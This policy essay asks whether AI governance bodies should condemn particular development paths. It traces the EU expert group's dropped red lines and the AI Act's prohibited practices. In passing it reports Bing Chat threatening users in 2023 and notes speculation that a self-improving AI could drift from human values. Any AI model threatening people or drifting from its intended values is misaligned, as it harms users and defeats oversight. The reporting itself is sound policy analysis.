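# Should AI governance bodies name particular AI development paths as harmful?

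## What it means for a governance body to name a harmful development path

An AI governance body is an organisation with a public mandate to assess, advise on or regulate artificial intelligence. Scientific panels, expert commissions, standards agencies and legislatures all count. They publish reports, standards and laws, and must decide how much to say in them about the kinds of AI developers choose to build. Some bodies only describe a kind of AI and list the ways it could do harm. Others also say that developers should not build it, or that the law should forbid it.

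A development path is a kind of AI that developers may or may not build. It can be distinguished by its goal, its design, its training method or how it is released. One such path is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Another is AI agents, which plan and use tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision. A governance body passes a verdict when it states that a path, or a use of AI, is harmful, or that governments should discourage or prohibit it. A neutral framework describes risks or ways to manage them without passing a verdict on what to build.

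A governance body that names a development path as harmful may lose support, funding, access or members (a political loss), or people's trust in its findings (a credibility loss). Staying silent can also lead to both kinds of loss, which defenders of neutrality tend to overlook.

### Who may say what, and about what

A scientific panel that reviews research for decision-makers usually has to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning it may inform a choice but not recommend one. The UN's scientific panel on AI and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change both work under this rule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, follows a similar rule. It surveys the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI but makes no specific policy recommendations. Its advisory panel, made up of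 nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, endorses no policy either.

An expert commission is freer than a standards agency to name a development path as harmful. A government appoints the commission to answer a question, the answer may well be a recommendation, and the government can ignore it. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI was such a body. Standards agencies write terms, tests and procedures, mostly for voluntary use. They can tell a developer how to manage a system's risks, but deciding whether anyone should build the system is normally outside their job.

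Prohibiting a development path is a job for legislatures, which tend to leave the detail to regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the United States, where Congress writes broad statutes and federal agencies turn them into specific rules. An agency publishes a draft rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule.

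Controlling a technological risk takes both knowledge and the capability to intervene. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides that capability into technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Scientific panels have plenty of knowledge but no legal authority, so their verdicts have an effect only if other people decide to follow them.

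The target of a verdict matters as much as who issues it, and the target can be a development path, a use or a company. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) discusses cases that illustrate the difference. Campaigners want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further intervention by a human operator. That is a verdict on a development path because it concerns what engineers may build. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law included a ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct. That is a verdict on a use because the same statistical software would stay lawful for other purposes. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from social media, built a search engine for faces and licensed it to more than 600 law enforcement agencies. If a regulator only ordered Clearview to delete its photographs,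 that would be a verdict on a company, and a competitor could still use the same method.

A single development path in general-purpose AI can lead to many different uses. A verdict against the path deprives society of everything it would have led to, including the good parts, while a ban on one use removes only that use. A body that names a path as harmful therefore needs a stronger argument than one that names a use.

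### From description to prohibition

Governance bodies rarely go straight from silence to a ban. Their statements fall on a scale, shown in the table for open-weight models. The first two examples paraphrase Bengio and colleagues, and the wording of the other three is invented.

| Statement | What the body commits itself to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the path is and what people do with it | Open-weight models bring research and commercial benefits, above all to people with few resources. |
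| Hazard finding | The path can cause harm; no estimate of how likely, no advice | Nobody can recall a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. |
| Conditional warning | The path is dangerous if a stated condition holds | If a model gives novices real help with biological weapons, releasing its weights endangers the public. |
| Discouragement | Developers, funders or states should choose something else | Developers should not release the weights of their most capable models. |
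| Prohibition | Nobody may do it, and someone will enforce this | No developer may release the weights of a model that fails the following test. |

A statement about a development path becomes a verdict when it discourages that path. A conditional warning is a borderline case because its force depends on who has to show that the condition holds. Putting that burden on the developer can move the warning much closer to prohibition. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not exclude the possibility that these would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Those releases would not have triggered a warning that applies "if the model helps novices", but they would have triggered one that applies "unless the developer shows that it does not".

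A red line is a limit, stated in advance, that no AI system or developer may cross. The prohibited practices in the European Union's AI law are red lines backed by penalties. A commission or panel can also declare a red line, but without the power to enforce it, the red line is only a strongly worded discouragement.

### Speaking before the evidence is in

One argument for naming a path early comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British historian of science David Collingridge. He described a dilemma in which, early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because nobody yet knows what the effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

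*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable, though people often cite it as a reason to give up. He favoured acting early, through arrangements that can be adapted as evidence comes in.

The evidence dilemma in AI policy is closely related to Collingridge's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) introduced the term for the position of policymakers who must weigh imminent advances without a large body of evidence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge's dilemma arises because control gets harder with time, whereas the evidence dilemma arises because capabilities change faster than researchers can collect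 and assess evidence of their effects on society. A technology could present either problem alone, but general-purpose AI seems to present both.

If a development path does become harder to control over time, the case for naming it harmful can weaken even as the evidence of harm grows. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes this point about risks that cascade through complex systems, where acting on limited information might prevent a harm that a later, better informed intervention could no longer stop. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) also draws on complexity, but warns that early interventions can lock systems into trajectories that are hard to correct through later regulation. It recommends treating policies as provisional and building in revision and rollback from the start. The two positions are compatible if the early step is easy to undo, which is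 a reason to prefer early discouragement to early prohibition. A commission can withdraw a sentence in a report more easily than a parliament can repeal a statute, though withdrawing it publicly can be embarrassing.

A verdict might also give funders and states something to coordinate on. Neutral principles have done this poorly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI from companies, governments, professional societies and others. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents that called for more disclosure differed over what developers should disclose: source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, even investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical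 fixes. A funder cannot tell from "be transparent" which grants to refuse, whereas "do not fund weapons that pick their own targets" settles at least some applications. How far funders follow such statements is an empirical question.

The remaining argument for naming is that it holds developers responsible for choosing to build a system. They have to explain why they built it, whereas a neutral framework requires them to explain how they managed its risks. Developers' design choices shape what millions of people can do, and they make many of them in private. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that a technology's architecture regulates behaviour much as law does, through choices that may escape legislative scrutiny. Whittlestone and Clarke likewise complain that technology companies make many important decisions out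 of sight of the public and even of governments.

### Reasons to hold back

The simplest objection to naming a development path as harmful is that nobody knows enough to do so. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements of this view to argue against it. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors hold that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt highly committal policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. The investor Martin Casado wants to see the marginal risk first, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

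Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory attract less study, and unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent decades calling for more evidence before any action was taken. That history is a good reason to question motives, but it does not show that a given call for evidence is wrong, and some of the people making such calls today have no product to protect. Casper and colleagues make fairly modest recommendations. They list 15 goals for rules that would bring evidence to light, and a body could adopt all of them without judging any path harmful.

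Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper are in the writing group of the 2026 safety report, and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers. The four seem unlikely to sign a common recommendation on, for example, open-weight models. A neutral mandate lets people who disagree about policy write a joint account of the facts they agree on, and naming a development path as harmful would put that at risk.

States pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Governments create most international bodies and nominate their experts, and they can stop doing so. Effective bans need wide agreement, and one state can use another's refusal as an excuse for its own. Whittlestone and Clarke note that the US government has pointed to China's unlikely consent as a reason not to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons itself. If a body names a path that a large member state is pursuing, that state may leave, and the body would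 lose access to its data and laboratories. Naming a path can also exceed a body's mandate. If governments founded a panel on the promise that it would not prescribe policy, even a correct verdict breaks that promise.

A body that names a development path as harmful has to define it. Whittlestone and Clarke expected this to be a problem for the Commission's proposal, because it is very hard to determine whether a given system counts as "manipulative" or "exploitative". Definitions can also go out of date because of what lawyers call the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Bengio and colleagues describe a shift that illustrates this, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves. Until recently, developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them with more data and computing power. Since the start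 of 2025, the gains have come increasingly from refinements after initial training and from extra computing at the time of use. A definition written in 2023 that identified the dangerous path by the computing power used in initial training would have missed these newer sources of improvement.

The standard remedy is technology-neutral regulation, in which lawmakers define a rule by an effect or a function and leave the technique open. A rule against deceiving consumers, for example, applies to chatbots as well as brochures. This approach has some merit because AI mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes in a discussion of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance. But technology neutrality almost by definition rules out judging particular paths, since a path is a technology or a way of making one. It also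 works badly where the danger lies in the design itself and appears in many uses at once. Maas proposes a middle course, which is to focus on AI capabilities. A rule about what a system can do still applies when the training method changes, and it covers the system before anyone uses it. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) doubts that any fixed scheme will hold, and criticizes the EU's AI law for categories that assume people can define and contain risk in advance.

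### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. gives the best-known statement of the worry about trust. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles that experts can take. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choices, often to one preferred outcome. The honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies or widens the choices, like a travel website that shows every flight without telling the customer where to go.

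Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the stealth issue advocate, who pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. He thinks honest brokering is best done by committees with authority and good connections to policymakers, and that these committees can lose legitimacy when they start advocating. On this view, a scientific panel should be more reluctant than any other body to name a development path as harmful, because honest brokers are much scarcer than advocates.

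An honest broker differs from a neutral framework, though. A broker who lays out the options for a risky kind of AI has to include the option of not building it, with its likely costs and effects. Many frameworks cover only how to manage systems that somebody has already decided to build. By Pielke's test, such a framework has narrowed the choice, and because the narrowing is unstated, it comes close to stealth advocacy.

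Pielke also allows that the right role depends on the situation, and contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. People in the path of a tornado want the same thing, so a forecaster who shouts "get to the cellar" doesn't go against anyone's values. AI raises both kinds of question. Whittlestone and Clarke think it fairly uncontroversial that society should avoid accidents that kill thousands, but they expect lasting and reasonable disagreement over how much inequality to accept for faster growth, or how much privacy to give up for better medicine. A governance body therefore needs far less agreement about values to condemn a path for risking mass death than to condemn it as unfair, provided that experts agree on the facts. Experts on AI often disagree on the facts, so the body often lacks the forecaster's justification, which depends on people being able to see the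 tornado.

Tran and colleagues looked for Pielke's roles in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They extracted the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues interpret such differences as ways of broadening or narrowing the regulator's choices. The count is evidence against the suspicion that industry floods regulators with technical material, but it is a weak test of brokering, because an advocate can cite a hundred papers that all support the same position.

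Some critics think the honest broker does not exist. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a partisan. This partisan admits that interests and values guide all analysis, including their own, and uses analysis to help solve a common problem.

### How much evidence is enough

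An argument from the philosophy of science supports the critics. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot establish the facts and leave the values to politicians, as the ideal of a neutral panel supposes. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People demand more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, so equally good evidence could justify accepting the second claim but not the first.

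Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid accepting hypotheses by reporting a probability and letting others decide. The statement that the probability is p is itself a hypothesis, and the scientist has to accept it on evidence that falls short of proof.

The reply is logically neat, but it may not settle much in practice. A careful panel can weaken its claims until nobody seriously doubts them. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* describes such strategies, catalogued by the philosopher Gregor Betz, and defends hedging when the bolder claim would depend on standards of evaluation that are not widely shared. That defence suits an international panel rather well. But hedged claims have consequences too. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to their models because of a finding as weak as "we could not rule it out."

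The philosopher Heather Douglas widened Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and finds this risk at every stage of research, not only at the conclusion. Her cases are studies that tested whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals that receive no dioxin also develop cancer, so researchers must choose how large a difference between the groups will count as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives, where a harmless chemical looks dangerous, but more false negatives, where a dangerous one looks harmless. Researchers cannot reduce both kinds of error within a given experiment. If they do not make their choice of standard public, politicians cannot correct for it afterwards.

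Other philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, had held that whoever applies the science is responsible for such consequences. Douglas replies that people take scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, and that scientists, like anyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. She allows values to help decide how much evidence to require, but not to count as evidence that a claim is true. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be value-free, which Douglas rejects, appears to have lost ground among philosophers since 2000.

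The argument shows that a governance panel that publishes a hazard finding has already judged how serious an error would be, and that it should state that judgement. It does not follow that the panel may tell governments what to do. Deciding that the evidence is strong enough to call a path dangerous is different from deciding that the danger outweighs the benefits, and scientists have no special authority on the second question.

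### An illustration with numbers

Rudner's threshold can be written as a formula, illustrated below with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that a path is harmful and q the chance that developers and governments follow a verdict against it. B is the harm they avoid by following a correct verdict, and C is the loss if they abandon a harmless path. K is what the body loses in members, funds or trust by speaking, and S is the blame it receives if it stays silent and harm occurs.

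The expected value of speaking is pqB − (1 − p)qC − K, and that of silence is −pS. Speaking comes out ahead when

p > (qC + K) / (qB + qC + S).

Suppose B = 100, C = 20 and K = 10. If everyone follows the verdict (q = 1) and nobody blames the body for silence (S = 0), the threshold is 30/120, so the body should name the path if it thinks the chance of harm is above 25%. If the chance of being followed falls to one in ten (q = 0.1), the threshold rises to 12/12, or 100%, and naming is never better than silence, however sure the body is. If the body is also blamed for silence (S = 12), the threshold falls to 12/24, or 50%.

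A legislature that can compel obedience is near the first case, and a panel that can only publish is nearer the second. Even if the two agreed on every fact about a path, it could make sense for one to speak and the other to keep quiet. This difference is due to K. If speaking had no drawback in itself and silence drew no blame, q would cancel out and the threshold would be C/(B + C), about 17%, for both.

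A larger harm also lowers the threshold. With q at one in ten and no blame for silence, raising B from 100 to 1,000 lowers it from 100% to about 12%. This reflects the familiar principle that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it must be before anyone may disregard it. *Gatekeeping* (2026) draws on Douglas to restate this principle. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks for this reason, while courts accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting innocent people.

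One problem with the formula is that it adds the body's own losses, K and S, to the public's, B and C, as though losing a member state and a public catastrophe could be measured in the same units. A body very afraid of blame might set S at 100. The threshold would then be about 14% when everyone listens and 11% when hardly anyone does, so the body would be most willing to issue warnings when people were least likely to act on them.

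## European Union: red lines removed from a report, then written into law

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked its 52 members to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment. Neither document would be binding. Members drew up red lines for the guidelines, but the group dropped them. Eleven weeks after publishing the guidelines, the group recommended a ban on one of the practices it had declined to rule out. In 2024 the European Union passed a version of that ban into law, along with seven other bans.

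### From red lines to critical concerns

The law firm Freshfields, which took part in some of the group's workshops, describes in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* an early draft that leaked before the official one. The leaked draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory".

By 18 December 2018, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public comment, the section had become "Critical concerns raised by AI". The group opened the section by admitting that its members "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raised concerns, and by asking for the public's views.

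The draft listed five areas. The group wrote that, by default, people should be assumed not to have consented to being identified. On covert AI, it held that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. It warned that large-scale scoring of citizens' moral character by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, but it accepted scoring in limited fields such as schools and driving licences, ideally with a way to opt out. It supported a European Parliament resolution that called for a common, legally binding position on lethal autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons might reduce collateral damage.

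Under the fifth area, longer-term concerns, the group named three development paths: AI systems with subjective experience, AI systems that form their own moral judgements and act on them, and artificial general intelligence that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. Footnotes explained that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights. They added that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived self-improvement. The group called all this speculative and perhaps very unlikely, and asked mainly for research to reduce the uncertainty. Although this was a mild hazard finding, members fought over it more than over anything else in the document.

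The draft received more than 500 comments. The final text, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), appeared on 8 April. It sets seven requirements for AI systems, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, and has a checklist for testing each. The critical concerns now appeared as examples in a closing section, alongside examples of AI's benefits. The long-term concerns were reduced to a footnote, which said that some members took such risks seriously and "many others consider this unrealistic".

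The final text does contain one general rule for stopping a project. If nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting principles, work on the system "should not proceed in that form". The rule covers development as well as use, so on paper it is broader than the list of concerns. But it doesn't name any system. It also leaves the developer to judge whether an acceptable trade-off exists, and developers who want to build something will usually find one.

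### Who took them out

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, gave the best-known account of these changes to the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. By his account, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define what nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate covertly. Industry members then successfully pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document.

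Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, was also a member and told the journalists much the same. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology industry association DigitalEurope, made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The group's make-up makes the story somewhat more plausible. In his March 2019 slides, *AI at the service of society*, Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta count lobbying associations as well as companies as industry, which gives 26 industry members, half the group.

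Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but neither Metzinger nor anyone else did. She also reports that the most controversial points, such as artificial general intelligence, often did not split the group between industry and everyone else. Members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting.

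These accounts mostly concern different deletions, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. Metzinger and Pachl blame industry for the loss of the term "red lines". Klöver and Fanta themselves report that resistance to including long-term risks came from the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. So industry pressure may explain why the group stopped ruling out certain uses, while a quarrel among academics explains why it stopped discussing self-improving AI.

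The consensus rule also helped anyone who wanted a sentence removed. It protects a minority from a majority, as Smuha points out, but it also gives every member a near-veto, and a flat statement that something must never happen is an obvious target. The threat to leave is a small example of the political damage such a statement can do. A body that depends on its members' signatures can lose some of them over one page about events that even its drafters thought improbable.

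Metzinger overstated his case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The final guidelines describe certain fundamental rights as absolute and give human dignity as an example, but the group no longer applied those principles to particular systems.

Another member, Gry Hasselbalch of the Danish organisation DataEthics.eu, was happier with the result. In *A human centric approach to AI*, written on the day of publication, she called the negotiation a success and the public story of industry against civil society very simplistic. But she thought that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation "with a univocal message". She noted that Europe had drawn such lines before by excluding some work on human cloning and genetic modification from its research funding. Refusing funds can discourage a development path long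 before there is a product to ban.

### Ethics washing

Metzinger's slides define "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In a newspaper article published with the guidelines, he accused industry of doing this. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", in passages that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He also dismissed their central idea, trustworthy AI, as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. But in the same article he judged them the best in the world on their subject, and said the United States and China had nothing comparable.

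Others shared the complaint. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström endorsed Metzinger's remarks on ethical whitewashing. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the lawyer Molavi Vasse'i said the guidelines delayed effective law enforcement.

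Smuha answers that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted binding rules were blaming the wrong people. Plenty of European law already applied to AI, nobody had declared a pause on new laws, and the same experts were about to advise on regulation. The group had also assigned a small team of lawyers to remove any hint that ethics could replace law.

The charge of ethics washing is partly that the guidelines delayed regulation, and there was some delay. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. But by the summer of 2019 the Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose a law on AI within her first 100 days in office. Although the proposal did not come until April 2021, these events fit poorly with a scheme to prevent regulation altogether.

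The claim about motive is harder to check, partly because the Commission refused a request for the experts' declarations of independence. It said they contained personal data, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The same article notes that the campaign group Access Now, one of the few civil society organisations in the expert group and a critic of industry's dominance there, also takes money from technology companies. Removing the red lines therefore damaged the guidelines' credibility, which might not have happened if outsiders had been able to see who argued for what, and with which interests.

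### The recommendations of June 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's second document, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), followed on 26 June and was much blunter. The group wrote that governments might be tempted to secure society with a pervasive surveillance system, but that this would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019).

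*Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, whose founders worked on the document, highlights 15 recommendations. They include a ban on AI-enabled scoring of individuals on a mass scale, restraint in mass surveillance, and limits on the development of automated lethal weapons. Another recommendation, to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders, brought back the phrase "red lines", although the group was now asking someone else to define them.

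Dignum, one of ALLAI's founders, had threatened to leave over speculative risks in the spring, but in June she was proud of a document that called for an outright ban. She had evidently objected to that subject, not to verdicts in general.

In June the same people agreed to a verdict they had been unable to agree on in April. The difference in audience probably helped. The April guidelines were for developers and companies, which would decide for themselves whether to follow them, while the June recommendations were for European institutions and governments, whose work includes prohibiting things. It may also have helped that mass scoring looked like someone else's practice, since a practice is politically easier to condemn when nobody in the room is selling it. *An EU Approach to AI*, from the Irish policy institute IIEA, suggests reading the call for a ban as implicit disapproval of the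 scoring system then on trial in China.

The verdict also appeared in a document that otherwise favoured AI. The IIEA notes that the experts warned against prescriptive regulation because it might hold back innovation. Access Now's *European Union: more big words on AI, but where are the actions?* welcomed the proposed ban on scoring but complained that the document's overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as soon as possible. Fanny Hidvegi, who represented Access Now in the group, found the document vague about safeguards, red lines and enforcement.

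The recommendations had no immediate effect. When the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group protested in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The 2021 proposal did include a ban on social scoring. It is hard to say how much the experts influenced this, since members of the European Parliament and campaigners were also asking for prohibitions.

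### The prohibited practices

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Article 5 originally contained eight prohibitions, which took effect on 2 February 2025.

| Prohibited practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | It must distort their decisions and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same test of distortion and harm |
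| Social scoring | The score must lead to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping facial images to build recognition databases | Only if the scraping is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety systems are exempt |
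| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data is exempt |
| Live biometric identification in public spaces by police | Allowed for listed purposes, such as finding missing persons or preventing terrorist attacks |

Almost all of these concern how a system is used. For example, BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that employers may not use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' emotions. A shop that uses the same software on its customers does not break this prohibition, but the Act classes the system as high-risk, so it is lawful if the developer and user meet a list of duties.

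The ban on scraping comes closest to naming a development path as harmful, because it prohibits a way of making a product. Unlike an order against Clearview AI alone, it applies to anyone who offers or uses a system that does this scraping in the EU.

### Social scoring, element by element

Social scoring was on Metzinger's list, in the 2018 draft and in the 2019 recommendations, so it shows what happens to a red line when lawyers turn it into workable law. Under Article 5, nobody may market, deploy or use an AI system that rates or sorts people over time by how they behave socially, or by personal traits that the system knows, infers or predicts. The ban applies only if the score leads to detrimental treatment of a person or group, and that treatment takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or both.

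Suppose a city's housing office uses AI to rank applicants by their unpaid tram fares over the last three years, and moves those with low scores down the waiting list. The data have nothing to do with housing, so the system is illegal however small the drop. If the office used unpaid rent instead, the data would come from the same context, and the system would be illegal only if the penalty were disproportionate. Refusing a home to someone who once paid a week late would probably be disproportionate, but asking for a larger deposit from someone who had stopped paying for a year might be legal.

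The ban on social scoring has no list of permitted purposes, unlike the ban on live facial recognition, so its limits depend on how the Act defines the practice. The Act's preamble also protects lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. A bank may therefore assess whether a customer is likely to repay a loan, provided it meets the relevant duties.

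The Commission published 135 pages of non-binding guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union will have the final say on what the article means. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission treats profiling, as data protection law defines it, as a form of evaluation, so some profiling could count as social scoring. The Commission's example of an unacceptable practice is an insurer that uses people's spending and other financial information to decide their eligibility for life insurance. Yet the Act lists AI for assessing risk and setting prices in life insurance as high-risk, and therefore lawful. The insurer's practice is presumably prohibited because what people spend their money on has little to do with how long they will live.

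In 2018 the experts worried about social scoring by public authorities, and the Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited only scoring by or for such authorities. The final law also covers companies, but an enforcing authority must now establish several facts before it can call anything social scoring.

### What developers may still build

Article 5 bans selling, deploying or using certain systems, but not building them. The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory may therefore develop a social scoring system and publish a paper about it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

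The table below follows the concerns of the 2018 draft into the Act.

| Concern in the 2018 draft | What the group did in 2019 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mass scoring of citizens | Recommended a ban | Prohibited if it meets the conditions above |
| Identification without consent | Urged restraint in surveillance | Two narrower bans, on live identification by police and on untargeted scraping |
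| Covert AI | Raised the possibility of regulation | Allowed, with a duty to disclose |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Recommended monitoring and restricting their development | Outside the Act |
| Conscious or self-improving AI | Cut to a footnote | No prohibition |

The concerns about uses mostly became rules of some kind, but those about development paths did not. This is partly because, under EU law, member states keep control of their own defence. The EU also regulates AI largely through product safety law, which gives legislators an established way to regulate what people sell but a much weaker way to regulate what they research. A preference for technology-neutral rules also discourages legislators from singling out particular development paths.

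The Act does set separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and its enforcement powers still start on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

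This is a hazard finding with obligations attached. The law treats large models as dangerous enough to need supervision, but does not suggest that developers should refrain from making them. It slightly favours one controversial path, because it excuses developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission may order a developer to restrict or withdraw a particular model, but that would be a verdict on one product after an investigation. Campaigners for international red lines want limits that apply before anyone trains the model.

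The threshold also shows how hard it is to define a path. The Act counts all the computing power used in training, including later refinements, but not the extra computing power used when the model runs. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, so the number constrains regulators less than a fixed definition would.

### How the list changes

The Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs amending. The Commission can change the high-risk list itself, within limits. Changing Article 5 requires a new law agreed by Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council, which makes bans equally hard to add or remove.

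In 2025 the Commission asked the public for evidence for this review as part of a wider consultation on high-risk systems, to which the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) contributed. The first change, however, came through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the Commission had proposed to lighten and simplify the Act and make European business more competitive. Parliament included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, in its negotiating mandate. Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May 2026.

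The first amendments to the AI Act since its adoption entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They add two prohibitions to Article 5. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendments also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

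The European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, as saying that nudifier apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". The harm was familiar and had identifiable victims, so legislators did not have to forecast it. The ban also took away little of value, because nudifier apps have hardly any use besides abuse.

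General image generators are a harder case because many of them could produce the same pictures if their developers installed no safeguards. The new ban could change how developers build all image generators or only remove a few disreputable apps, depending on how strictly the authorities treat these general models.

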